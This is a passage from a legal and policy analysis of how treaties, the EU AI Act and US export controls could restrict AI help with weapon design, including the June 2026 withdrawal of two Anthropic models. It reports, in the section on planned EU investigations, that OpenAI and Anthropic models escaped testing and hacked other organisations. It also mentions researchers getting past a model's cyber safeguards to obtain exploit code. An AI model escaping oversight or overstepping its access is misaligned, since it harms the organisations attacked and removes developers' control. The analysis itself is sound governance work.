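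Most governments have supported resolutions on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly adopted its first in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Russia and India voted against it. A second passed a year later by 166 votes to 3. It led to informal consultations in New York in May 2025, which were open to all UN members, not only parties to the CCW. The United States voted for both resolutions but against a third, which the Assembly's disarmament committee approved in November 2025 by 156 votes to 5. Russia also voted against it.

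None of these resolutions opened treaty negotiations, but they kept the subject under discussion in a second forum, which gives the majority some leverage in Geneva. If the CCW produces nothing by 2028, the Assembly could vote to call a negotiating conference.

In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi made their own statement on human control of military AI. Presidents Biden and Xi had similarly affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Agreement between the two governments matters because either can block consensus in Geneva. However, a presidential statement is much easier to make than a treaty and easier to abandon, and it creates no offence for which a company could be prosecuted.

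The Security Council has also begun to take an interest. An informal group of experts on technology, peace and security first met on 18 November 2026. Six days later, Guterres told the Council that "killer robots must have no place in our future", according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

### The landmine and cluster munition treaties

Twice before, governments that could not get a ban through the CCW have gone elsewhere and negotiated one without the main military powers.

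The first case was anti-personnel landmines. In May 1996 the CCW's parties agreed to tighten their rules on mines but not to ban them. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa and sign a complete ban by the end of 1997. They negotiated the text in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed a vote, and 122 states signed it in December. The treaty came into force in March 1999. The United States, Russia, China and India did not join.

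Norway led a similar effort on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. It began in February 2007, governments agreed on the text in May 2008, and the treaty took effect in August 2010. The same four powers did not join. In 2011 the United States backed a weaker protocol in the CCW, and about 50 states objected that it would make some of these weapons acceptable again. The protocol failed because the CCW requires consensus, which in this case protected the stricter treaty.

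Both treaties forbid their parties to help "anyone" do what they prohibit, and both require criminal penalties. The treaties have also affected companies in countries that never joined. Belgium, Ireland and several other states banned certain investments in the makers of cluster munitions, and some banks and pension funds sold their shares in these companies. Textron, the last American manufacturer, announced in 2016 that it would stop making the weapons. It blamed the political environment, which had made it hard to get approval for foreign sales. This pressure did not involve inspectors, and a listed AI company with customers and shareholders in many countries might be vulnerable to the same kind.

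The main arguments for repeating this with autonomous weapons are speed and stronger terms. Each treaty took less than two years from the first invitation to an agreed text, and reluctant states could not dilute it by threatening to block it. The parties to the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The treaties also made the weapons embarrassing for states that did not join. The United States, for example, greatly restricted its use of landmines for many years without joining the landmine treaty.

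Several governments argued against leaving the CCW when they met in September 2026. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but warned that splitting the talks between forums would deepen divisions. South Korea wanted all the major states involved so that the rules would be practical. Russia, which can block agreement in the CCW, called discussion in other forums counterproductive. The basic objection is a good one, because a treaty that Austria and Mexico obey but Russia, China and the United States ignore would cover few of the autonomous weapons that armies are likely to use.

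Recent wars have strengthened that objection. Russia has used cluster munitions extensively in Ukraine, and Ukraine has used them too. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Lithuania left the cluster munition treaty in 2025. Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland then left the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. States seem to keep such bans most easily when they do not expect to need the weapons.

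Autonomous weapons are also harder to stigmatise than mines. Mines are easy to recognise, and surgeons could show the public what they did to children. An autonomous drone may look exactly like one flown by a human, and its owner could turn on the autonomy with a software update. Investigators would often struggle to establish whether it was operating autonomously when it fired.

Countries have two options between staying in the CCW talks and leaving them. One is to use the convention's Article 8, which requires a conference on a new protocol if a majority of the parties ask for one. Panama suggested in September that the parties explore this option. The 66 parties that Stop Killer Robots counted would be just enough to call a conference, if all of them agreed to ask for it. They might still be unable to adopt a protocol there, because Article 8 requires new protocols to be adopted in the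 same way as the original convention, which was adopted by consensus.

The other route is through the General Assembly. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. The treaty's supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. Russia, China and India abstained, but China joined the treaty in 2020. A majority could adopt the expert group's draft in the same way in 2028, and would then have a treaty text that the major powers had helped to write.

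A treaty without the major powers would be less effective at banning weapon-design assistance than at banning landmines. Many countries made landmines, so a treaty among willing countries closed factories. If the United States and China stayed out of an AI treaty, its members would have no authority over how a company in San Francisco or Hangzhou trains its models. The European Union has tried to gain some influence over such companies by regulating access to its market.

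## The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act applies to any company that offers AI in the European Union's 27 member countries, wherever the company is based. It entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chat services, began a year later. The Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies directly, without an implementing law in each country. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can therefore fine a developer in San Francisco or Hangzhou without waiting for the American or Chinese government to act.

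The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risk that their models will help with weapon design, but it does not ban such help. This requirement is weaker than a ban in some ways, but a careless developer can breach it without knowing about any weapon.

### How the Act applies to foreign companies

Article 2 covers every developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether paid or free. The EU regulates what companies offer on its own territory, so it does not have to claim jurisdiction over harmful effects from abroad. A developer outside the EU generally must appoint a representative inside it. Being based in the United States is no protection, according to Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin, whom The Next Web quoted in August 2026.

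Suppose again that a Californian company runs its model on computers in Finland, and the model helps a user in Brazil to plan an attack in Japan. If the company also offers the model in the EU, the Act applies to it. The Commission could ask whether the company had tested the model and given it proper safeguards, though it could not punish anyone for the attack itself. The company would have a poor defence if it replied that the Act concerns risks "at Union level" and that nobody in Europe was hurt, because a model that helps an attacker in Brazil would presumably help one in Belgium too.

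### Which models pose "systemic risk"

The duties that matter most for weapons apply only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". This risk must come from the capabilities of the most advanced models and be able to spread at scale, according to the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' wide reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety or society.

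In practice the main test is computing power. The Act presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) notes that this threshold captured all the leading models of the time. The Commission can also designate a smaller model based on factors such as its number of users, its autonomy and the tools it can use, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass the threshold, which may be before training ends.

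Computing power is a poor guide to the danger of specialised software, such as the drug-discovery model that proposed toxic molecules in 2022. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose only if it can produce language or turn text into images or video. Software that designs proteins or molecules usually does neither. The Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. Most specialised biological tools therefore probably fall outside the strictest rules.

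### What developers must do about weapons

Article 55 gives the developers of models with systemic risk four main duties:

- Evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests, in which specialists try to make it misbehave.
- Assess and reduce the systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using the model.
- Keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
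- Protect the model and the computers it runs on against intruders and thieves.

The article does not mention weapons, but the Act's preamble does. Its list of risks that deserve attention includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, such as the ways AI could lower the barriers to developing, designing, acquiring or using weapons. A preamble helps courts interpret a law but does not create duties of its own.

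*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out in more detail what developers should do. Every developer following the code must examine four risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The test for CBRN, which is close to uplift, is whether a model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious people, or significantly increases the harm they could do, at any stage from designing a weapon to using it.

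Under the code, a developer decides in advance how much risk it would accept, then tests the model and compares the results with that limit. It normally also has to bring in outside evaluators. If the risk is too high, the developer must add safeguards or withhold the model. It might filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse, monitor requests, or restrict some abilities to vetted users. It also sends the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

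The weak point is that each developer decides how much uplift is too much. One company might withhold a model that saves a trained chemist a month of work on a nerve agent, and a competitor might release a similar model. The AI Office can challenge either decision, but neither the Act nor the code sets a numerical limit on uplift.

The code is also voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign in 2025. Companies that do not sign must still meet the duties in Article 55 and show how they do so. Signing does not prove compliance either. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, confirms that such codes do not create a legal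 presumption in a developer's favour.

A developer would therefore breach the Act by failing to test whether its model gives useful answers about nerve agents or to take adequate steps against such answers, even if no customer ever asked for one. Giving such an answer is not a breach in itself. The Commission can fine a developer for negligence, whereas the criminal laws that resolution 1540 requires usually depend on knowledge or intent.

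### The ban on nudification apps

European lawmakers have shown that they can ban a particular kind of AI output. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Lawmakers added the ban in the July amendments, less than five months before it took effect. Michael McNamara, one of the members of parliament who led the negotiations, called it "an outright ban", according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*.

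A company may not offer a system intended to make the forbidden material. A company that offers a general image generator breaks the ban only if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result, users can get them without significant technical changes, and the company lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent them and correct misuse. An organisation that uses a system breaks the ban only if its purpose is to make the forbidden material.

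Lawmakers could write a ban on weapon-design assistance in the same way, covering tools intended for designing CBRN weapons and general systems that foreseeably help design them and lack reasonable safeguards. This would add little to Article 55 for the largest chat models, but it could also cover a small commercial chemistry program, because the Act's list of banned practices applies to AI systems of any size.

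The penalties would be heavier too. A company that breaks one of the Act's bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Agent Liability EU, a guide to the Act's penalties. The maximum fine for neglecting the duties in Article 55 is less than half that. A large company can therefore face a bigger fine for failing to stop fake nudes than for failing to stop help with biological weapons. This is hard to defend if the fines are supposed to reflect the harm.

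The ban would be harder to apply to weapons. A moderator can usually recognise a fake nude by looking at it, and then only has to check whether the person shown consented. But an explanation of how a toxin enters a cell looks the same whether the person who asked for it wants to develop a drug or poison someone. Lawmakers could limit the ban to a few steps with almost no peaceful use, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with its Schedule 1 chemicals, but it would then miss the ordinary steps that attackers also need help with.

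Amending the Act would be politically easier than reaching agreement at the UN, because the European Parliament and the member governments can do it by majority vote and no single government has a veto. The Commission must also review the list of banned practices regularly, so it will have repeated opportunities to propose a ban covering weapons.

### Military systems and open-weight models

The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. The preamble justifies this partly on the ground that public international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 24*). For autonomous weapons, that means the talks in Geneva. A European defence laboratory could use a purpose-built AI system to design a missile without breaching the Act. If the laboratory designed a biological weapon, its government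 would breach the Biological Weapons Convention, but the AI Office would have no power to intervene.

The word "exclusively" keeps this exclusion from covering everything an army buys. A developer that sells one model to both soldiers and the public still has its ordinary duties for the public version. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that it will be difficult to distinguish national security, which the Act excludes, from public security, which it does not. A police unit that uses AI to search for a bomb-maker could plausibly claim either purpose.

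According to Steptoe's *Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI models* (2024), developers that release an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) under a free and open-source licence do not have to prepare certain technical documents, unless the model poses systemic risk. If it does, the duties in Article 55 apply in full.

Those duties are harder to meet for a model that people can download. The code calls for safeguards that withstand attempts to trick or retrain the model, taking into account how the developer releases it. A developer cannot monitor how people use the model on their own computers or cut off their access, so it would have to either rely mostly on keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model or not release it. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model counts as its new developer only if the changes take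 roughly a third or more of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes far less, so whoever does it would usually have no duties under these rules.

### Powers and fines since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began, the AI Office gained the power to enforce them. Before then, it could only discuss them with developers. Developers that released a model in Europe before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026).

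The Commission can now demand documents and information. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, with access to the source code if necessary. Its experts could, for instance, ask a model for help with a pathogen and judge whether the answers would be useful. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may then request that the developer reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores such a request.

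The Commission's powers have gaps. The July amendments let AI Office staff enter business premises, copy records and question employees when supervising finished AI systems, such as a chat app, but not when enforcing the duties on the underlying models. The premises must also be in the EU, while the most useful records about an American model may be in California.

The maximum fine for the developer of a general-purpose model is 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The Commission can fine a developer for breaching the Act, giving misleading answers, ignoring requests or refusing to allow an evaluation, but only if it finds that the developer acted intentionally or negligently.

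A developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to 3% of that, or €600 million, even if only a tenth of its sales were in Europe. For any developer with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, because that is more than 3% of its turnover.

Actual fines could be much lower. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the developer made under the code of practice. It must also show the developer its preliminary findings and hear a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

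Political pressure may restrain the Commission more than these procedures do. In July 2026 it fined Google $1 billion under a separate law on digital markets, and President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs in response, The Next Web reports. If a large fine on an American AI company led to tariffs, European exporters could lose far more than the fine raised.

### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

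The first serious test of these powers concerns the incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models escaped from testing and hacked other organisations. The Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission had sent its first formal requests for information by early September, without naming the developers that received them.

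*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had both voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent the two companies formal requests. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. Monitoring is particularly relevant to weapon design because it is how a developer would notice a customer working on a weapon.

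On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings against either company, found a breach or imposed a fine.

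The main legal question is whether the Act covers accidents during testing, and some lawyers think it does not. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and that the definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models at that stage.

Article 55 also supports the Commission's case, because it requires developers to deal with risks from a model's development as well as its sale or use. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), an exception for purely internal uses of a model does not extend to models with systemic risk. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The research exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but an escape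 is not such testing, because the Act uses that term for deliberate trials outside a laboratory.

Much may depend on whether the company was already selling the same model in Europe. If it was, an exclusion for work done before a model goes on the market is a weak defence. If the model was unreleased, the sceptical lawyers seem to have the better reading of the text, although the company would still have to account for the incident in its risk assessment before any release.

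The answer matters for weapons because developers often discover during testing that a model could help someone build one. If the exclusion covers all such work, the Commission may have little authority over a dangerous model that a company keeps for its own staff. An employee could misuse that model or an intruder could steal it.

### If a developer leaves the European market

A developer that stopped offering its models in Europe would avoid most future duties under the Act. It would remain liable for earlier breaches, but the Commission might struggle to collect a fine from a company with no European assets, since American courts generally do not enforce foreign fines. The Act also covers foreign AI systems whose output people use in the EU, but that rule concerns finished systems and does not clearly extend Article 55's duties to a withdrawn model.

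A European company might still build a product on the withdrawn model. Under the Commission's guidelines, the company that brings the model into the EU counts as its developer if the original developer has clearly excluded the EU market. The European company would then have to assess the risk that a model it did not train would help design weapons, so most companies would probably choose another model.

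A developer is unlikely to leave the EU completely, because the EU has about 450 million people and many large corporate customers. It is more likely to withhold or delay a single model. Meta did this in 2024, when it withheld from Europe a model that could handle images and blamed unpredictable regulation. The Commission spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed to share it in June 2026. According to IAPP, a Commission spokesperson had said that the August powers would secure access if needed. Those powers might not apply to a model that its developer had never offered in Europe.

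Withholding a model from Europe would do little to protect Europeans from weapons. An attacker in Europe could disguise their location to use the service, and a pathogen designed elsewhere could spread to Europe. The Act protects people best when developers stay in the European market, because a company usually trains one model for the whole world, and a model trained to refuse weapons questions will refuse them outside Europe too. The company could still apply stricter filters and monitoring to European customers alone. Only the US government could regulate the rest of an American developer's business.

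## United States export controls and the withdrawal of two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, three days after their release. Export controls require a government licence before goods, software, know-how or services go to foreign recipients. The Commerce Department secured the withdrawal within hours. The government's stated worry was hacking, not weapon design, but the same body of law restricts American help with foreign weapons.

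### The letter of 12 June

The models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, are two versions of the same system. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners who defend computer networks. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

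On Friday 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Amodei that Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign country or "any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order also shut out some of Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and that night it switched off both models for everyone.

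Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. Commerce had often sent such letters to chip companies about Chinese customers that might be involved in weapons of mass destruction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but it had never sent one this broad.

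In the letter, Lutnick warned that foreign military intelligence services, including those of China and Russia, might use the models, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)). David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the Amazon method made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the flaws minor and later reported that every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic is not a neutral judge, but other researchers could repeat its test, whereas Lutnick's letter contained no technical details to check.

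Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon method in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June Lutnick let an approved list of organisations use Mythos 5 again but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

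In exchange, Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company did not keep these promises. The promises resemble some of the duties in the EU's AI Act. Commerce obtained them from one company in 18 days, while the EU took years to legislate its duties for every large developer.

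### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary framework

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that seemed to rule out this kind of control. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other "trusted partners", and could choose those partners with officials. The order says that nothing in this part authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

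The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. The order does not mention biology or chemistry as criteria for this decision, so a model that was highly capable of designing pathogens but only mediocre at hacking could fall outside the framework.

OpenAI was the next company affected. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Commerce had sent OpenAI no public order, and had little need to after what had happened to Anthropic. OpenAI said it did not think this sort of process "should become the long-term default", but that cooperating was the best route to a wider release. The administration cleared that release in early July.

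The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. Outsiders do not know which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether it stops a developer from sharing a model with other governments. Conner's earlier piece for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but officials now influence what standards a model must meet, who gets early access, and when it is released to the public. The group Protect Democracy is suing to make the government release information about the framework, according to Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

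The order itself, however, has no penalty for a developer that declines to take part, and according to another article in Just Security, courts would quickly stop a mandatory scheme that lacked a basis in statute. But Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control office, told a House committee in July that companies now know it has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's pathway (S&P Global (2026)). Conner's description therefore seems right for the largest American developers, although applicants under a normal licensing system would be able to read the rules.

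### Whether a model's answer is an export

Kessler's office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover dual-use items, including software and technical know-how. The June letter cited both the statutory power to put interim controls on emerging technology and a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries. Neither provision defines using a model over the internet as exporting it.

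BIS had long taken the opposite view. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it advised companies that giving foreigners remote access to software is not an export if they receive no technology or source code, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it. The military intelligence rule is also a poor fit, because it concerns particular countries, while the letter covered all foreigners.

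The regulations treat some disclosures inside the United States as exports. If an American engineer shows controlled technology to a Chinese colleague in Texas, that counts as an export to China. But a disclosure counts only if it "releases" the technology, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that a chat service does this. Customers send questions and get answers, but they never see the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run a copy.

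Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can send a model millions of questions and train a copy on the answers, which is called distillation. A good response, given in the essay, is that the regulations do not treat handing a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes work backwards from the program to its source code. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* makes the broader point that these laws deal with separate transfers of an identifiable item, whereas anyone can use an online model at any time.

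The government's case is stronger if the export is the model's answer. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, a definition that arguably covers some of what a model writes. The control lists include many dangerous pathogens and toxins, and equipment for growing them.

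Suppose a user in Brazil asks an American model how to produce a listed toxin in quantity. If the model repeats a textbook, the answer is probably outside the regulations, which exclude published information. If it works out a method that nobody has published, the answer looks a lot like controlled technology, and sending it to Brazil looks like an export. The user's intentions would not change whether the answer is controlled, but they would affect whether BIS granted a licence.

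Lutnick's letter did not rely on this theory. It named the two models rather than particular answers, and did not identify any controlled item that they would help someone make. If Commerce adopted the theory, a developer could be liable for an answer that no employee had read, because BIS can impose civil penalties for an unlicensed export even if the exporter did not know it was breaking the rules. To let chat services keep operating, Commerce would probably have to specify which safeguards were sufficient, and it would then in effect be regulating weapon-design assistance.

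### American rules on helping foreign weapons programmes

Two older rules fit weapon design much better than the June letter did, because they regulate help.

The first is in the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover items designed for military use, including missiles, nuclear weapons and chemical and biological warfare agents. An American company needs approval to send foreigners technical data, such as blueprints, for anything on the munitions list, or to provide a "defence service", which includes helping a foreign person design, develop or produce a listed weapon. J. Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, went to prison for breaking these regulations by letting Chinese and Iranian graduate students work on an Air Force project about controlling drones with plasma.

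The regulations exclude public-domain information from technical data, but they require approval for defence services even if the American relies entirely on public information. This matters for AI because a chat model is often useful for picking out the right public facts and applying them to the user's problem. A human consultant who did that for a foreign missile designer would need approval. It is less clear that a company "furnishes" a defence service when its software answers automatically and nobody at the company knows what the customer is building. I am not aware of a court that has decided this, and the State Department could settle much of it with brief guidance.

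The second rule, in the Export Administration Regulations, bars "US persons", including American companies, from knowingly supporting the design, development or production of chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world without a licence. Similar restrictions cover nuclear explosives and missiles in many countries. Support includes any service that the company knows may assist such work, so the government would not have to prove that a model's answer was an export or that it contained controlled technology.

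This is probably the closest thing in American export law to a ban on weapon-design assistance. Like the laws that resolution 1540 requires, it is limited mainly by its knowledge requirement, but the regulations define knowledge broadly. Awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge, and officials can infer that awareness when a company deliberately avoids the facts. A developer with no monitoring could still plead ignorance, unless BIS could show that it had chosen not to look. BIS can also remove the doubt by sending the company a letter naming the customer or activity that now needs a licence. Such a letter would have a stronger legal basis than the one Anthropic received.

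Under both sets of regulations, a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. The maximum civil fine per violation, as set in January 2025, is about $1.27 million under the arms regulations and about $374,000 under the dual-use ones, or twice the value of the transaction if that is higher. These fines are small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, unless the government counts every answer as a separate violation. The government can also bar a company from exporting, which would be far worse than a fine for a developer with customers all over the world.

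### The Progressive and Bernstein

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are orders or licensing rules that block publication in advance. Two cases about dangerous technical information suggest how far the government can go, although neither reached a final ruling.

In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to secret documents and pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, whoever thinks of it. The government argued that the article was dangerous even if much of the material was already public, because Morland had put the pieces together. In *United States v.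 The Progressive*, a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked publication, reasoning that wrongly ruling for the magazine "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the article came out in November.

A chat model can do in minutes some of the assembling that took Morland months, so the government's argument applies fairly well to it. But the judge could read a finished article and weigh its danger. A model's answers don't exist until someone asks for them, so an order against the model also blocks a great many harmless answers. The ruling is also a weak precedent because it came from a trial court and no appeals court reviewed it.

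The other case began when Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program. The State Department told him the program was a munition and that he needed a licence. Bernstein sued in 1995, and in 1999 an appeals panel ruled two to one in his favour. The panel held that source code can be speech, because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. It found the licensing rules unconstitutional because officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline and did not have to defend a refusal in court. The full appeals court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000 and the rehearing never took place.

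Anthropic's weights have a weaker claim to free speech protection than Bernstein's code, because people can't read billions of numbers to learn an idea. The model's answers are more like ordinary speech, at least for the person who wants to read them. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing system anyway. This is sensible, because clear standards, deadlines and appeals would make the system fairer to developers even if the Constitution didn't require them. The June letter had none of these, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts most of Commerce's decisions from the usual court review.

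Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, challenged the letter in court on 23 June. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers and that the model's output is informational material that American sanctions law protects. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court with little to decide.

The Constitution does not protect a company that knowingly helps a particular customer build a nerve agent. It is harder to say how much ordinary science the government may block to stop that customer.

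### The November rule on advanced chips

American export law has less direct control over developers in China, but those developers want American chips. Chinese companies that could not import the best chips had been renting them in data centres outside China. A new BIS rule restricted this on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

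"Significant" means more than 12 million units on the regulators' scale of processing performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips. A data centre that already sold this much to such customers has 90 days to get a licence, or it may "face future export restrictions". Companies cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work between sites that operate as one. The rule also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except when the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

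BIS (2026) says the aim is to close a way around existing limits on chip shipments, so the rule affects foreign developers only indirectly. It can make training slower and more expensive, but the licence requirement depends on where a customer has its headquarters and how much computing power it uses. A Chinese developer with excellent safeguards against weapon design therefore faces the same requirement as one with none. Commerce could try to change this by granting licences on condition that the customer tests its models for dangerous capabilities and lets someone check the results. The Chinese government would probably object, but a company short of computing power might be interested.

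Small specialised models would fall outside this rule too, since training one may take far fewer than 760 chips. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, as many Chinese companies do, export controls do little to restrict that copy.

The same rule formally repealed most of a Biden-era regulation that would have put the weights of some advanced models on the control list. BIS removed the list entry that came closest to covering the two Anthropic models five months after it had treated access to them as an export.

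### Speed against discretion

The best argument for export controls is that they take effect much faster than action by the European Commission or the Security Council. If a developer discovered that its new model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, and refused to withdraw it, an "is informed" letter might be the only tool that could take it offline the same day.

But Commerce moved quickly partly by skipping the steps that catch mistakes. Kessler told Congress that Commerce had not sent the Anthropic letter to other departments for review, because such letters don't require it. Rasser (2026) complains in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government has no standard way to evaluate these risks and no proportionate remedies. Commerce might, for example, have given Anthropic a week to fix the filter. Commerce also had trouble looking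 impartial. The administration had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the June order. The feud may have had nothing to do with the decision, but outsiders can't tell because the government did not publish its reasons.

Export controls also restrict access by nationality, which has little to do with whether someone wants to build a weapon. The June letter barred Anthropic from serving a hospital in Toronto but not an American terrorist in Ohio. Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from everyone else. A developer that verified its customers' nationality could have kept serving Americans, and future developers may well prepare to do this.

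Foreign governments had no say in these decisions. Resolution 1540 requires states to control exports of weapons-related materials, but it does not authorize the United States to decide which AI models the rest of the world may use. The withdrawal hurt network defenders and angered Europeans, according to CEPA, and some European lawmakers saw it as a reason to build their own models. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that buyers who fear being cut off will turn to other countries' products even if they are worse. If those products also had weaker safeguards, a control meant to prevent misuse could make it easier.

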